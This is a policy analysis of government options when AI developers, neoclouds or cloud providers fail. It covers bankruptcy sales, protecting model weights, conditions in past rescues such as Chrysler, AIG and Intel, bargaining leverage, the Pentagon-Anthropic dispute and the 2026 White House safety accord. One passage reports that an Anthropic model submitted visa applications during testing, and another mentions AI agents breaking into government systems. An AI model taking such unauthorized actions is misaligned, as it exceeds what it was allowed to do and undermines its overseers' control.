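A bankruptcy court usually tries to get the best price for creditors, but the highest bidder may not be the safest owner. The fiber-optic company Global Crossing went bankrupt in January 2002, and Hutchison Whampoa of Hong Kong planned to buy control of it with a Singaporean partner. Hutchison withdrew after US officials raised security concerns. The partner then bought 61.5% of the company for $250 million under a security agreement with the US government.

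The government can control a sale to foreign buyers without rescuing the company. But the Global Crossing sale took almost two years, and AI chips that last six years would lose a third of their life in that time. Foreign investment review also doesn't cover an American buyer that wants to remove a model's safeguards or publish it for anyone to use. If a careless buyer offered $6 billion for a developer and a careful one offered $5 billion, the creditors would prefer the careless buyer. Congress could require every buyer of a dangerous model to meet security standards, which in this example would cost the creditors $1 billion but wouldn't cost taxpayers anything.

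A model could also leak before the sale. A company running out of cash may cut its security staff, and angry or frightened employees may take files with them. In the earlier example, good security cost a developer $80 million a year. The government could fund six months of that security for $40 million, far less than a rescue would cost.

The chips are a smaller risk because the government can restrict their export. But it would have to watch many more sellers after a crash, and some lenders might sell to middlemen without asking where the chips were going.

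Safety research is vulnerable in a crash because it brings in little revenue. Ramzanali expects struggling technology companies to pause spending on research and development. Suppose each of five developers spends $200 million a year on making AI safer, one fails, and the others halve their spending. The total would fall from $1 billion a year to $400 million. The government could replace the missing $600 million with grants, as long as the surviving developers let outside researchers work with their most advanced models. A crash might also slow the development of more dangerous models, which would give safety researchers some time to catch up.

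### When intervention would be justified

Direct help makes more sense for workers than a rescue. Louisiana Economic Development, a state agency, estimates in *Hut 8 Selects Southeast Louisiana* that the West Feliciana project will create 268 jobs, 193 of them indirect. Most of the jobs at risk in a crash are in construction, and repaying lenders would not restart construction when there were already too many data centers. If 500,000 people lost their jobs, paying each $500 a week for 26 weeks would cost $6.5 billion.

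The failure of one neocloud would rarely justify intervention. Another company can run its machines, and its lenders knew they were taking a risk. At most, the government might lend money for electricity and staff while a court found a buyer. At the earlier estimate of $300 million a year for a large data center, three months would cost $75 million.

The failure of many neoclouds at once could do wider harm, but only if the losses threatened otherwise healthy insurers or banks. The Fed could then lend to those firms against good collateral without helping the neoclouds or their shareholders. State guaranty funds already protect some savers, typically covering annuities up to $250,000 if an insurer fails, and a federal agency insures many traditional company pensions. Ordinary retirement accounts have no such protection against investment losses.

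A government rescue of a leading developer would be justified only if essential users could not switch to another model in time, no acceptable company would buy the developer, and the government could not protect the developer's models by controlling the sale. Even then, the developer should go through bankruptcy first. If the government paid Anthropic's bills outside bankruptcy, much of the money would go to chipmakers and cloud companies to honor the $895 billion of commitments.

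Bankruptcy lets a company cancel contracts it no longer needs, so the government would have to lend it much less. If Anthropic's revenue fell by half and its costs stayed the same, it would lose about $9 billion a quarter. If $12 billion of those costs were for computing and it could cancel half of that spending, the loss would fall to about $3 billion. The government could lend that amount for a few months and require repayment before the older creditors are paid.

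A hyperscaler is the least likely of the three to fail and the hardest to replace. Banks, hospitals and government agencies keep their data and software on Amazon's, Microsoft's and Google's clouds, and many would need months or years to move. No competitor would have enough spare machines to take over all of Amazon's customers. Meta would be easier to let fail because fewer essential services run on its computers, though bondholders who rely on its guarantees would suffer losses.

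Intervention would be justified if a big cloud provider were about to shut down and private lenders refused to fund it even in bankruptcy. The government would need to pay for operations directly, because helping the provider's lenders or workers would not keep the service running for customers. Shareholders and bondholders would still take their losses. The government could act faster if the provider had a resolution plan, which sets out in advance how to close or transfer a failed firm while its essential services continue. Large banks have had to write such plans since the 2008 crisis, but cloud companies have not.

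## Have conditions on past rescues been enforced?

The government would probably attach conditions to a rescue of a cloud provider or an AI developer. In past American rescues, officials usually enforced the terms that protected public money. Their record is more mixed on terms with other aims, such as saving jobs or getting banks to lend.

| Rescue | Public support | What the government took | Main monitor | Financial result for the public |
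|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lockheed, 1971 | Up to $250 million of loan guarantees | Fees and collateral | A three-member federal board | Gain of about $30 million |
| Chrysler, 1980 | $1.2 billion of guarantees, out of $1.5 billion authorized | Fees, collateral and warrants | A federal board with three voting members | $311 million from the warrants, plus fees |
| Airlines, 2001 | Up to $5 billion of grants, and about $1.6 billion of guarantees | Fees and warrants for the guarantees, nothing for the grants | A federal board | Loss of several billion dollars, because of the grants |
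| Banks, 2008 | About $205 billion of share purchases | Preferred shares and warrants | The Treasury and a special inspector general | Gain of about $20 billion |
| AIG, 2008 | Up to $182 billion of loans and investments | About 80% of the company, interest and fees | The Federal Reserve, the Treasury and the inspector general | Gain of about $23 billion |
| General Motors, 2008–2009 | About $50 billion of loans and investments | About 61% of the company | A Treasury team and the inspector general | Loss of about $11 billion |
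| Airlines, 2020–2021 | About $59 billion of payroll support, mostly grants | Repayable notes and warrants | The Treasury | Large net cost, with about $557 million back from warrants |

The last column compares the money paid out with the money that came back, but it leaves out the risk taxpayers carried in the meantime.

### Lockheed and Chrysler

Lockheed ran short of cash in 1971 after it spent heavily on a new airliner, the L-1011, and lost a series of contract disputes with the Defense Department. The General Accounting Office's *Guidelines For Rescuing Large Failing Firms And Municipalities* (1984) explains that the law guaranteeing Lockheed's loans required collateral and banned dividends on the company's common stock. A board made up of the Treasury secretary and the heads of the Federal Reserve and the SEC could replace managers and block asset sales. The law, U.S. Congress' *Public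 Law 92-70* (1971), also made lenders pursue their own remedies before they could claim on the guarantee.

The financial terms of Lockheed's loan guarantee worked. Its guaranteed borrowing peaked at $245 million in 1974, and private credit replaced it in October 1977. *Implementation of the Emergency Loan Guarantee Act* (Staats, 1978) reported that Lockheed had paid $26.5 million in fees and that the Treasury would receive $30.5 million after interest and expenses. But the fees look low for the risk. If the guaranteed loans averaged $200 million over six years, Lockheed paid about 2.2% a year, when its net worth had fallen below $30 million.

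The government had much less success enforcing its right to inspect Lockheed's records. In August 1975, a Senate hearing revealed that the company had paid at least $22 million in bribes to foreign officials or political organizations. Lockheed's chairman admitted that some of the money had helped sell the L-1011, which the guaranteed loans were financing. When the GAO asked for the names of the recipients and the contracts involved, Lockheed refused to provide them.

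Both the law and the guarantee agreement gave the GAO access to Lockheed's books. But the GAO's head told the Senate that the agency had no direct way to get the records because it could not issue a subpoena. *GAO Report on Emergency Loan Guarantee Act* (Staats, 1976) adds that the SEC had obtained a court order for documents that presumably contained the names. The SEC's chairman sat on the guarantee board, but the SEC got its order through its ordinary powers as a market regulator. If the board had treated Lockheed's refusal as a default, it would have endangered $195 million of guaranteed loans.

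An early GAO report summarized the agency's position on access to the board's own records, which suggests that the agency had trouble getting information from the government as well.

Congress set stricter conditions for Chrysler. The company could get federal loan guarantees only if workers, banks, suppliers, dealers and others contributed at least $1.43 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chrysler Corporation Loan Guarantee Act of 1979* (2008). A federal board had to approve Chrysler's operating and financing plans and any asset sale above $5 million.

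The board also had to confirm that Chrysler was following its plans before it issued each guarantee. Chrysler borrowed the money in three parts, two in 1980 and one in 1981, so the board could have withheld the next guarantee if the company had broken its promises. Workers accepted lower pay, and banks gave up interest and exchanged some debt for shares and warrants. The Heritage Foundation's *The Chrysler Bail-Out Bust*, a critical account by a conservative think tank, says that Chrysler effectively went bankrupt and that its creditors took sizeable losses. This weakens the claim that the guarantees prevented a bankruptcy, but supports the view that the board enforced its terms.

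Chrysler repaid its loans in full in 1983, seven years before the final deadline, but it had help that doesn't appear in the loan program's accounts. In 1981 Japan agreed, under American pressure, to limit its car exports to the United States, which let American carmakers charge more. Car buyers therefore bore some of the cost of Chrysler's recovery.

Congress was less successful when it wanted something other than repayment. Supporters of the rescue hoped to preserve jobs, but the law set no minimum number, and by 1984 Chrysler employed about half as many people as before. They also valued its new fuel-efficient K-car, but the law did not require the company to keep developing such cars. It did require Chrysler to write an energy-saving plan and set up an employee share scheme, which most of the people the GAO asked thought unnecessary.

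### From the airlines to General Motors

Congress approved a rescue of the airlines within two weeks of the 11 September 2001 attacks. The government paid grants quickly and with few conditions, but airlines that wanted a loan guarantee had to apply to a board and accept limits on executive pay. The board turned down United Airlines in December 2002, and United filed for bankruptcy within days. Officials could be strict because they had not yet guaranteed any of United's debt.

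Under the 2020 package, airlines that took payroll support could not lay off workers against their will before 1 October. They complied, and when the rule expired, American and United put about 32,000 workers on unpaid leave. The rule still let airlines pay workers to leave voluntarily, and thousands left. Staff shortages then contributed to cancellations when passengers returned, so the rule did not fully achieve its purpose of keeping a workforce ready for the recovery.

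Bans on dividends and share buybacks also applied to the airlines until September 2022. Such bans are easy to enforce because any investor can see whether a company has paid a dividend.

In the 2008 bank rescue, the Treasury bought shares in about 700 banks, partly so that they would keep lending, but it set no target for measuring whether they did, and at first it didn't make them report how they used the money. It did limit dividends and executive pay, and several large banks hurried to repay in 2009, partly to escape the pay limits. The Open Markets Institute says the 2008 rescues had "extremely favorable conditions" for the companies. That is a fair description of the lending terms, but less so of the price AIG paid.

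AIG had to give the government a stake of almost 80% to get its first emergency loan. In March 2009 it still paid about $165 million in bonuses to staff in the division whose trades had nearly destroyed it. Officials said they could not legally stop the bonuses because AIG had promised them before the rescue, but they could have made the first loan conditional on changes to those contracts. Congress later gave the Treasury power over pay at the companies that had received the most help. The Treasury cut pay sharply in 2009, but by 2012 it was again approving raises and multimillion-dollar packages, which the special inspector general criticized.

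Officials were toughest with General Motors. The Bush administration made the first loans in December 2008 on condition that the company produce a credible plan to become viable. In March 2009, the Obama administration rejected the plan, forced out the chief executive and gave the company 60 days to prepare a better one. General Motors entered bankruptcy on 1 June, with government money to keep its factories running.

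The threat was believable because officials could let the company go bankrupt without closing it. The company's rescue still cost taxpayers about $11 billion, while the bank rescue made money despite weak terms on lending. A profit is therefore weak evidence that officials enforced the conditions.

### What Intel promised in return for its grants

The CHIPS Act of 2022 is the closest precedent for public support of AI infrastructure, because it subsidized expensive facilities for a technology that Congress considered vital to security. In November 2024, Intel signed its main grant agreement with the Commerce Department, for up to $7.865 billion to support factories in Arizona, Oregon, New Mexico and Ohio, with $65 million for training workers.

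Commerce would pay Intel as it reached construction milestones. Intel had to share part of the cash flow from any project that did better than expected, follow workforce policies and report on its progress. The CHIPS Act also barred it for ten years from major expansions of chip production in China and certain other countries. Commerce's rules generally define a major expansion as an increase of more than 5% in a plant's capacity, although the rules are looser for older types of chip. Intel could have to repay the money if it broke the restrictions.

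Nine months later, the Trump administration gave up many of these conditions in exchange for shares. Under the deal of 22 August 2025, the government agreed to pay Intel money it had already awarded: $5.695 billion remaining from the grants and $3.175 billion for Secure Enclave, a program to make chips for the military. In return, Intel would issue up to 433.3 million shares, about 10% of the company. Intel said it had already received another $2.2 billion in grants.

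The amended grant agreement, attached to Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025) of 27 August, describes the changes as partial payment for the shares and warrants.

| Original condition | After August 2025 |
|---|---|
| Intel receives money as it meets project milestones | Removed, and Intel received the remaining $5.695 billion at once |
| Intel shares unusually high cash flow from its projects | Removed |
| Intel follows workforce policies and reports to Commerce | Removed, except for what the law requires |
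| Intel may have to repay money if it doesn't complete projects on time | Kept, but with a much weaker definition of completion |
| Intel limits chip production in China and certain other countries | Kept |
| Intel limits joint research and licensing with certain foreign entities | Kept |
| Intel doesn't spend the grants on dividends or share buybacks | Kept |
| Intel doesn't sell control to prohibited foreign buyers | Kept, but possibly for a shorter time |

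The deal made the repayment clause for unfinished projects much weaker. The agreement now counts all of Intel's projects as complete once its total eligible spending on them equals the maximum award of $7.865 billion. Intel certified in the same deal that it had already spent at least that much. On a plain reading, a factory in Ohio that was still under construction therefore counted as complete.

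The amended agreement may also have weakened the limit on selling control of Intel. It treats a breach of that limit as a default only if it happens before completion, which seems to have already happened. However, Intel's summary still lists the restriction as active, and the government could use its general powers over foreign investment to block a sale.

Intel also gained the right to move grant money between projects, as long as no project received more than $3 billion. It could therefore spend the $1.5 billion that Commerce had awarded for Ohio on its factories in Arizona.

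The limits on China are the strongest of the remaining conditions. They are fairly specific, and the penalty is repayment of some or all of the grants. The government's 10% stake in Intel would make them only slightly more expensive to enforce. If Commerce reclaimed the full $7.865 billion and Intel's market value fell by the same amount, the stake would lose about $790 million, leaving the government about $7.1 billion better off.

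### What the government can do with its Intel shares

The government's stake in Intel gives it little formal control. It has no board seat, according to SiliconANGLE's *Trump says US government will take 10% stake in Intel* (2025). Under the terms in Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025) of 22 August, the Commerce Department must vote for the board's nominees and proposals and against any that the board opposes, unless the law requires otherwise. The department may vote as it likes on actions that would violate the share agreement, make it harder for Intel to comply with that agreement, or seriously damage Intel's relationship with the government.

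These exceptions protect the deal itself, but they would not let Commerce use its votes to make Intel finish the Ohio factory or hire more workers.

The government also took warrants to buy another 240.5 million shares at $20 each. It can use them only if Intel's stake in its foundry business, which makes chips for other companies, falls below 51%. This condition is easy to measure, and breaking it would not require Intel to repay anything. At the early November 2026 share price of $56.28, using the warrants would have given the government a profit of about $8.7 billion at other shareholders' expense, before allowing for the effect of the new shares on the price.

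But the penalty shrinks as Intel's share price falls. If the price fell below $20, the warrants would be worthless, just when Intel might most want to sell the foundry. A fixed fine would deter a sale better in a crisis, though a struggling company would find it harder to pay. The warrants also expire in August 2030.

Commerce placed 158.7 million of its Intel shares in escrow, to be released as the government pays for Secure Enclave. If the government never makes some of the payments, for whatever reason, it gets half of the remaining escrowed shares free and Intel cancels the rest. This gives the government a reason not to pay if Intel does badly. If it withheld the full $3.175 billion, it would give up 79.4 million shares, so it would come out ahead financially if the share price were below about $40. But it would also lose the military chips, which may matter more.

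Intel warned investors that the Commerce Department could change the share agreement without Intel's consent if future laws required it, and that a court might find the deal unauthorized. It added that a contract with the government can be hard for a company to enforce.

### What has happened since the conversion

The government's Intel shares have been profitable so far. *The Government's $37 Billion Intel Round Trip Is a Warning* (Phillips, 2026) valued all 433.3 million shares at about $61 billion on 22 June 2026 and $24 billion on 6 November. Even the lower value was 2.75 times the $8.9 billion of grants. Both valuations include the shares placed in escrow, which the government had to earn through its Secure Enclave payments.

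That gain doesn't show whether the grants achieved their original purpose. The Commerce Department had been paying for new factories, but accepted weaker promises about them in exchange for shares. A high share price could help Intel pay for the factories but doesn't oblige the company to build them.

Richard Paisner, an Intel shareholder, is challenging in court how the government obtained its stake in the company. He sued Intel's directors and the Commerce Department in federal court in Delaware on 10 April 2026, and says the board gave in to extortion. Justia's *Paisner v. Tan et al* (2026) classifies the case as a review of an agency decision.

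Internal Intel documents from the case partly support his account. *‘Rejection will have consequences’* (Stan, 2026) relays a WIRED report that a Commerce lawyer warned Intel's chief financial officer against the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation". The lawyer accepted that the board could refuse, but said he couldn't predict the consequences. He also told the company to consider the value of having the administration on its side, including with customers. According to the board's minutes, the proposed terms were not attractive to the company. The directors approved the deal two days later.

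Intel's lawyers say that the board did negotiate and won better terms, including immediate payment of the grants. The judge was due to hear the case on 10 December 2026. A similar challenge to the AIG rescue had little practical effect. In 2015 a court ruled that the Federal Reserve had no legal power to demand the AIG shares, but it awarded the shareholders nothing, and an appeals court threw out the ruling two years later.

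The Intel case weakens the argument that conditions are safer in a signed contract than in a president's order. Both sides had to agree to the changes, but Intel had good reasons to agree. It received its money at once, escaped many of its obligations and avoided a dispute with an administration that had just called for its chief executive to resign. An AI developer could make a similar bargain over safety tests. The main limits on China, which Congress had written into the CHIPS Act, outlasted the other conditions. If Congress wants a condition to survive, it should write it into law and bar the agency from waiving it without a public vote.

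### What went with enforcement

Officials enforced conditions more reliably when they could measure compliance. They could easily see whether an airline had laid off workers or Chrysler had raised the required money, but not whether a bank was lending "enough". When the federal government rescued New York City in the 1970s, the law required the city to balance its budget by 1982, and it did. A measurable condition also has to match its purpose, or a company may meet the condition without serving the purpose, as airlines did when they avoided layoffs by paying workers to leave.

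A monitor needs some independence and a way to compel answers. The GAO was independent of Lockheed but couldn't force it to hand over records. Chrysler's monitors had more power, but the GAO was less independent in that rescue because its head was a voting member of the board it reported on. A program to support AI infrastructure could avoid both problems by giving an outside auditor subpoena power and no role in approving the money.

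These cases include fewer penalties short of default than one might expect. Lockheed's inspection clause had no obvious one, while the Intel warrants do. Limits on dividends and executive pay acted partly as penalties at the banks, since companies that disliked them could escape by repaying. The GAO thought that warrants could also encourage early repayment. That incentive suits conditions that should end with the loan, but an AI developer might repay early to escape safety testing while its models were becoming more dangerous.

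Timing seems to have mattered most. The government got what it wanted from United Airlines, Chrysler and General Motors while it could still refuse to provide money, but it had less influence over AIG's bonuses after the first rescue agreement. Conditions on goals, like those on payments, are difficult to add later if nobody negotiates them at the start.

In the 1860s, as Brookings recounts, Congress gave railroads alternating one-mile sections of land along their routes and lent them money for 30 years at low interest. The railroads then borrowed more from private investors against the same assets. Congress had bargained at the start for cheap service for the government but not for fair rates for farmers, who had to wait until 1887 for protection.

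Open debate before a rescue may help produce better terms. GAO (1984) contrasted Chrysler's rescue, which followed intense scrutiny in Congress, with that of the bank Continental Illinois, which regulators reportedly arranged behind closed doors. But how much debate is possible often depends on how fast the crisis moves. Chrysler's negotiations took months, while AIG needed money within days. A failing AI company with enough cash for several months would give Congress more time than a bank facing a run.

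These few cases can't prove a general rule. They come from different industries, and officials learned from one rescue before designing the next. A company's recovery may also be the cause of its compliance rather than the result, since a recovering company can more easily keep its promises. If demand for Chrysler's cars had collapsed in 1982, the federal loan guarantee board might have waived terms it had enforced a year earlier.

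There is also a bigger gap in the evidence for AI, because none of these rescues tried to govern the safety of a fast-changing technology. Lockheed's airliners and Chrysler's cars had to meet safety rules whether or not the company took public money, and separate regulators enforced those rules. The rescue boards mainly had to protect loans and supervise restructuring. Unlike a ban on dividends, AI safety conditions would need continual rewriting, since a test designed for one model may miss the dangers of the next. Officials would have to do that rewriting after they had paid the money, when these cases suggest their bargaining position is weakest.

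## Does public money give governments more control over AI developers?

Once a government has paid an AI developer, it can keep tightening safety conditions only if the developer still needs something from it. That need gives the government governance leverage, which is the ability to change what the developer does. Public money can create this leverage, but a government will struggle to use it if it cannot let the developer fail.

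### A bargaining example

Suppose a developer is about to fail, which would cost the government $100 billion in lost taxes, emergency aid and disrupted services. Support would cost $20 billion. The owners' shares are worth nothing without support and $30 billion with it. (All these figures are invented.)

The government could threaten to refuse support unless the developer accepts safety conditions. But carrying out the threat would leave the government $80 billion worse off than paying, while the owners would lose only $30 billion. The owners can therefore offer a token promise and expect officials to give in.

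Now suppose the government has a resolution plan that lets another company take over the developer's essential services, so that failure would cost only $15 billion. Refusing would then be $5 billion cheaper than paying. Officials would have no reason to sign unless the conditions were worth at least $5 billion to the public, and the owners would accept conditions that cost them up to $30 billion.

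A common way to model such negotiations assumes that both sides split the total gain equally. Call the cost of failure F and the value of the conditions c, and suppose the conditions cost the owners as much as they benefit the public. The government gains F − 20 + c from a deal and the owners gain 30 − c. These are equal when

c = (50 − F) ÷ 2.

If failure would cost $15 billion, the government gets conditions worth $17.5 billion. But if it would cost $100 billion, the developer accepts no conditions and gets another $25 billion of support.

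Real conditions can be a better bargain than this. In the earlier term sheet, security and testing cost the developer about $100 million a year, and preventing the theft of a dangerous model could be worth far more than that to the public. Even a government with little bargaining power could probably get a developer to accept conditions at that cost.

### Timing, rivals and other sources of money

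Delay helps the side that can wait longer. A developer with six months of cash can hold out against officials who face an election in two months, but one that is about to miss payroll has to accept what it is offered, unless panic is spreading to other companies. In the equal-split example, if each day of panic added $5 billion to the $15 billion cost of failure, the cost would reach $50 billion after a week, and the government could no longer get any conditions.

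A government has more bargaining power over a failing developer when more rivals remain to take over its customers. Suppose there are three developers. The first two failures would each cost the government $10 billion, but the third would cost $80 billion because customers would have nowhere else to go. Officials can be strict with the first developer that asks for help, but they would have to accept almost any terms from the last. Developers also have a reason to take similar risks, since a government that could refuse to rescue one of them might have to rescue all three if they failed together.

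Other sources of money can eliminate the government's leverage. If a foreign sovereign fund offered to save the developer on terms that left its owners with $20 billion, public support would be worth only $10 billion more to them, and they would reject conditions that cost them more than that. The government would also have little reason to pay, because the developer would survive anyway.

Governments may gain little control over AI by helping the companies that most need public money. Feeley (2026), in *The Next Fannie Mae Is Made of GPUs*, reports that the neocloud CoreWeave borrowed at 2.25 percentage points above a benchmark rate in March 2026 and at 5.5 points above it by August. On a $10 billion loan, that difference adds $325 million a year in interest, though part of it reflects weaker customers behind the newer loan. A government could ask a lot of CoreWeave in return for a guarantee,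 but CoreWeave does not build the leading models. Anthropic does, and it was able to sell shares to the public in November.

### When the government has its own money at risk

A government that guarantees a developer's debt loses money if its own rules weaken the developer. Take the $9 billion guaranteed loan from the first section, with a 20% chance of default and a 40% recovery. Suppose safety officials want to delay a powerful model for six months of testing, and the lost sales would raise the chance of default to 30%. The expected cost to taxpayers rises by

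10% × 60% × $9 billion = $540 million.

The delay may still be worth it, but the Treasury now has a reason to argue against it.

Shares create the same conflict. If the government owned 10% of a company worth $850 billion, a rule that cut the company's value by a tenth would cost taxpayers $8.5 billion. *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026) reports that President Trump, in his October interview with TIME, boasted of the roughly $60 billion the government had made on Intel and mentioned its cut of some Nvidia chip sales. The Nvidia cut comes from sales to China, which the government also licenses on security grounds, so the government gives up revenue whenever it refuses a license.

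R Street argues that government ownership of important technology companies reliably leads to stagnation and cronyism. That overstates the case, since General Motors recovered while the government owned most of it, though carmaking changes more slowly than AI. People who want AI development to slow down may also not consider stagnation a failure. Cronyism is the more serious problem for safety, because officials who protect a favored company may excuse it from rules that its rivals have to follow.

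A developer might welcome this conflict of interest, as with OpenAI's proposed gift of a 5% stake. Tech Policy Press describes such a small stake as possible "political insurance" and warns that companies should not be able to buy their way out of accountability.

Public support would also bring a company into regular contact with officials. The leading developers would gain less from this because they already have that access. Anthropic's Dario Amodei, for example, dined with Trump on 27 September 2026, although the company owed the government no money. A struggling neocloud would gain much more from a permanent contact in the Treasury.

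Congress could reduce these conflicts by giving safety decisions to an agency that does not manage the shares or loans. But the president usually appoints the heads of both agencies, and would take the blame if a safety rule caused a costly default.

### How a rescue could speed up AI development

In September 2026, Amodei called for slower AI development, while Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, urged companies to "run as fast as you can", according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026). Lenders can also slow development, even if they aren't thinking about safety. Feeley reports that the price of the debt for Project Jupiter, a New Mexico campus that Oracle is leasing, fell from about 90 cents on the dollar in September to near 80 cents in October. Developers of similar projects will probably have to pay more to borrow, and may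 build less.

A government guarantee would remove the limit that cautious lenders place on a developer's spending. Suppose a developer wants to spend $20 billion a year on computing, but lenders will finance only $12 billion. The government guarantees the rest on condition that public researchers get 5% of the computing. The developer keeps $19 billion worth, 58% more than lenders would have allowed. The public gets some safeguards, but the guarantee also lets the developer move much faster.

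People who think the main danger is the speed of AI development could therefore reasonably prefer no public support to support with conditions. But a crash would not necessarily slow development in a useful way. Lenders cut off the least profitable companies, which may not be the least careful ones. Bankruptcies would also put many chips on sale at low prices, and a rich hyperscaler could use them to train larger models. A crash would mostly slow the construction of new data centers, so its effect on AI development might take a year or two to appear.

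A slowdown would also have a cost if it happened only in the United States, because China might keep building.

### What a creditor can see

A government that lends to a developer may learn things that a regulator would not, because a lender or guarantor can demand monthly accounts, copies of major contracts and site visits before it agrees to pay. This information would be useful in an industry where so much debt is off the balance sheet.

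A creditor would probably learn that a developer was running out of cash months before a safety regulator would. That matters for safety because a developer short of cash might release a model early to bring in revenue.

But accounts and site visits reveal little about what a model can do. Loan officials are not trained to test models, and the loan contract would have to let them share confidential information with people who are trained to do so. The government would also learn only about the companies it supported, so its access as a lender is mainly useful if Congress won't require every large developer to disclose the same information.

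### The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic

Advocates of conditions mostly assume that officials would use their leverage to make AI safer. But in 2026, the US Defense Department used its leverage to try to make Anthropic loosen its limits.

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI had defense contracts that restricted how the military could use their models. The Defense Department wanted to replace those restrictions with permission for "all lawful purposes", according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance within the United States.

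Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI* reports that the Defense Department threatened to use the Defense Production Act, and quotes Fortune's speculation that this would have been "a sort of soft nationalization". In March, after months of talks failed, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth instead designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. Trump told the whole government to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company.

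Courts have disagreed about whether this was legal. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one of the designations, along with Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. She called the designation unlawful retaliation (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). Her ruling still lets the Pentagon reject Anthropic's terms and buy from someone else (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*).

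On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation 2–1. According to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority accepted Hegseth's concern that an overly restricted model might shut down unexpectedly and cause a military operation to fail. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors.

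The Pentagon reasonably argues that elected governments, not suppliers, should decide which lawful weapons the armed forces use. Anthropic answers that AI is not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic surveillance on this scale violates basic rights. Whichever side is right, the case shows that different officeholders can use leverage over a developer for very different purposes.

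The case also shows how well a developer can resist when it has other customers. Anthropic says the designation cost it billions of dollars in business, but it kept its limits. A loss of $3 billion a year would be about 4% of its annual revenue at the rate it reached in the third quarter. If a government guarantee had backed most of its computing, losing that guarantee could have shut the company down, and it might have had to give in. Such a guarantee could have come under the Defense Production Act, so the government could have used the same law both to finance Anthropic and to threaten it.

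Congress could limit this risk by stating in the funding law what officials may ask for. For example, the law could let them demand stronger security but forbid them to make support conditional on removing a safety limit. The Pentagon would probably object, because the ban would also protect limits that it considers dangerous in wartime.

### What governments have obtained without a rescue

Governments already have other ways to influence AI developers, and a rescue would have to improve on them to be worth its cost.

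| Source of power | What the government can ask for | What happens if the developer refuses |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord, September 2026 | Safety teams, internal controls, outside auditors and board reviews | No set penalty, though the company risks a public dispute or a new law |
| Order on early access, June 2026 | A look at certain models before release | Nothing under the order |
| Government purchasing | Any term that the seller will accept | The government buys elsewhere, and may try to exclude the seller more widely |
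| The EU's AI Act | Documents, access to models and changes that reduce risk | Fines, or limits on selling the model in Europe |
| A loan guarantee with conditions | Any lawful promise that the developer made to get the money | The agreed fines, or no further support |

Trump signed the White House accord with SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. Vice President Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

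The original text had no dates, but the White House published some on 3 December. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each company is to have minimum standards for those controls and should aim to have independent board members meet to review compliance. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

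The administration has also threatened stronger action. In October, its AI task force told developers to report incidents in which models misbehave and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). A State Department spokesman said the task force acted after an Anthropic model submitted visa applications during testing (quoted in Gold, 2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*). Trump has threatened to penalize companies if their AI agents break into government systems, although he still opposes regulation. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering giving the accord legal force.

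The government got the six companies in the accord to promise to use outside auditors without lending them any money. It cannot yet show that the promise will achieve much, because a company could hire an auditor in December and give it little to examine. A funding contract or a law could require access to particular models and set a date for the audit report. A law would also cover Microsoft and Amazon, which are not part of the accord.

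The June order on early access has a similar weakness. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) notes that the order gives officials no power to approve or block a release. But they may have other powers to do so. In July, Axios' *The revolt against U.S. AI labs* (2026) reported that the administration was blocking access to some of the best American AI tools as companies were turning to cheaper Chinese models.

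The European Union's leverage over AI developers comes from access to its market. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model, require a developer to reduce a serious risk, and restrict or withdraw a model from sale. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with annual revenue of $68 billion, the rate Anthropic had reached by the third quarter of 2026, the maximum fine would be about $2 billion.

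The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to test them, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft. American supporters of conditions want much the same protections in return for public money, but the European Commission didn't have to pay for them. The Commission's power is limited, since a developer could keep a model out of Europe and the act exempts AI used only for military or national-security purposes. However, the act applies to developers regardless of their finances, and the Commission has no stake in their profits.

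### Would developers ask for nationalization?

Alex Karp, chief executive of Palantir, a data-analysis company that supplies the US military, predicted in June 2026 that AI companies would be fully nationalized. He said that Senator Sanders's proposal for 50% public ownership would look moderate within two years, according to The Next Web's *Palantir’s Karp says Sanders will regret only asking for 50% of AI*.

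By September, Karp expected AI developers to go to the government and say "nationalise us, please". A developer could face ruinous lawsuits if its model caused a disaster or misused its customers' data. *Palantir CEO Says AI Apocalypse Hype Is Mostly About Dodging Liability* (Novak, 2026) reports Karp's view that developers want the government to cap this liability, and that only nationalization would achieve it. Feeley extends this argument to data center loans and predicts that Washington will not let the data centers shut down.

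A government can cap AI developers' liability without owning them, as Congress did for nuclear plants with the Price-Anderson Act. Under nationalization, taxpayers would have to pay the damages or the victims would go without. Palantir CEO Alex Karp said that developers might ask for nationalization instead of selling shares to the public (Prior, 2026, *Palantir (NASDAQ: PLTR) CEO Alex Karp Says Major AI Firms May Skip IPOs*), but Anthropic listed its shares two months later. Trump has also ruled out nationalizing the leading developers. By early December 2026, none of them had publicly asked to be taken over, though a large disaster or a deep crash could change the minds of both the developers and the government.

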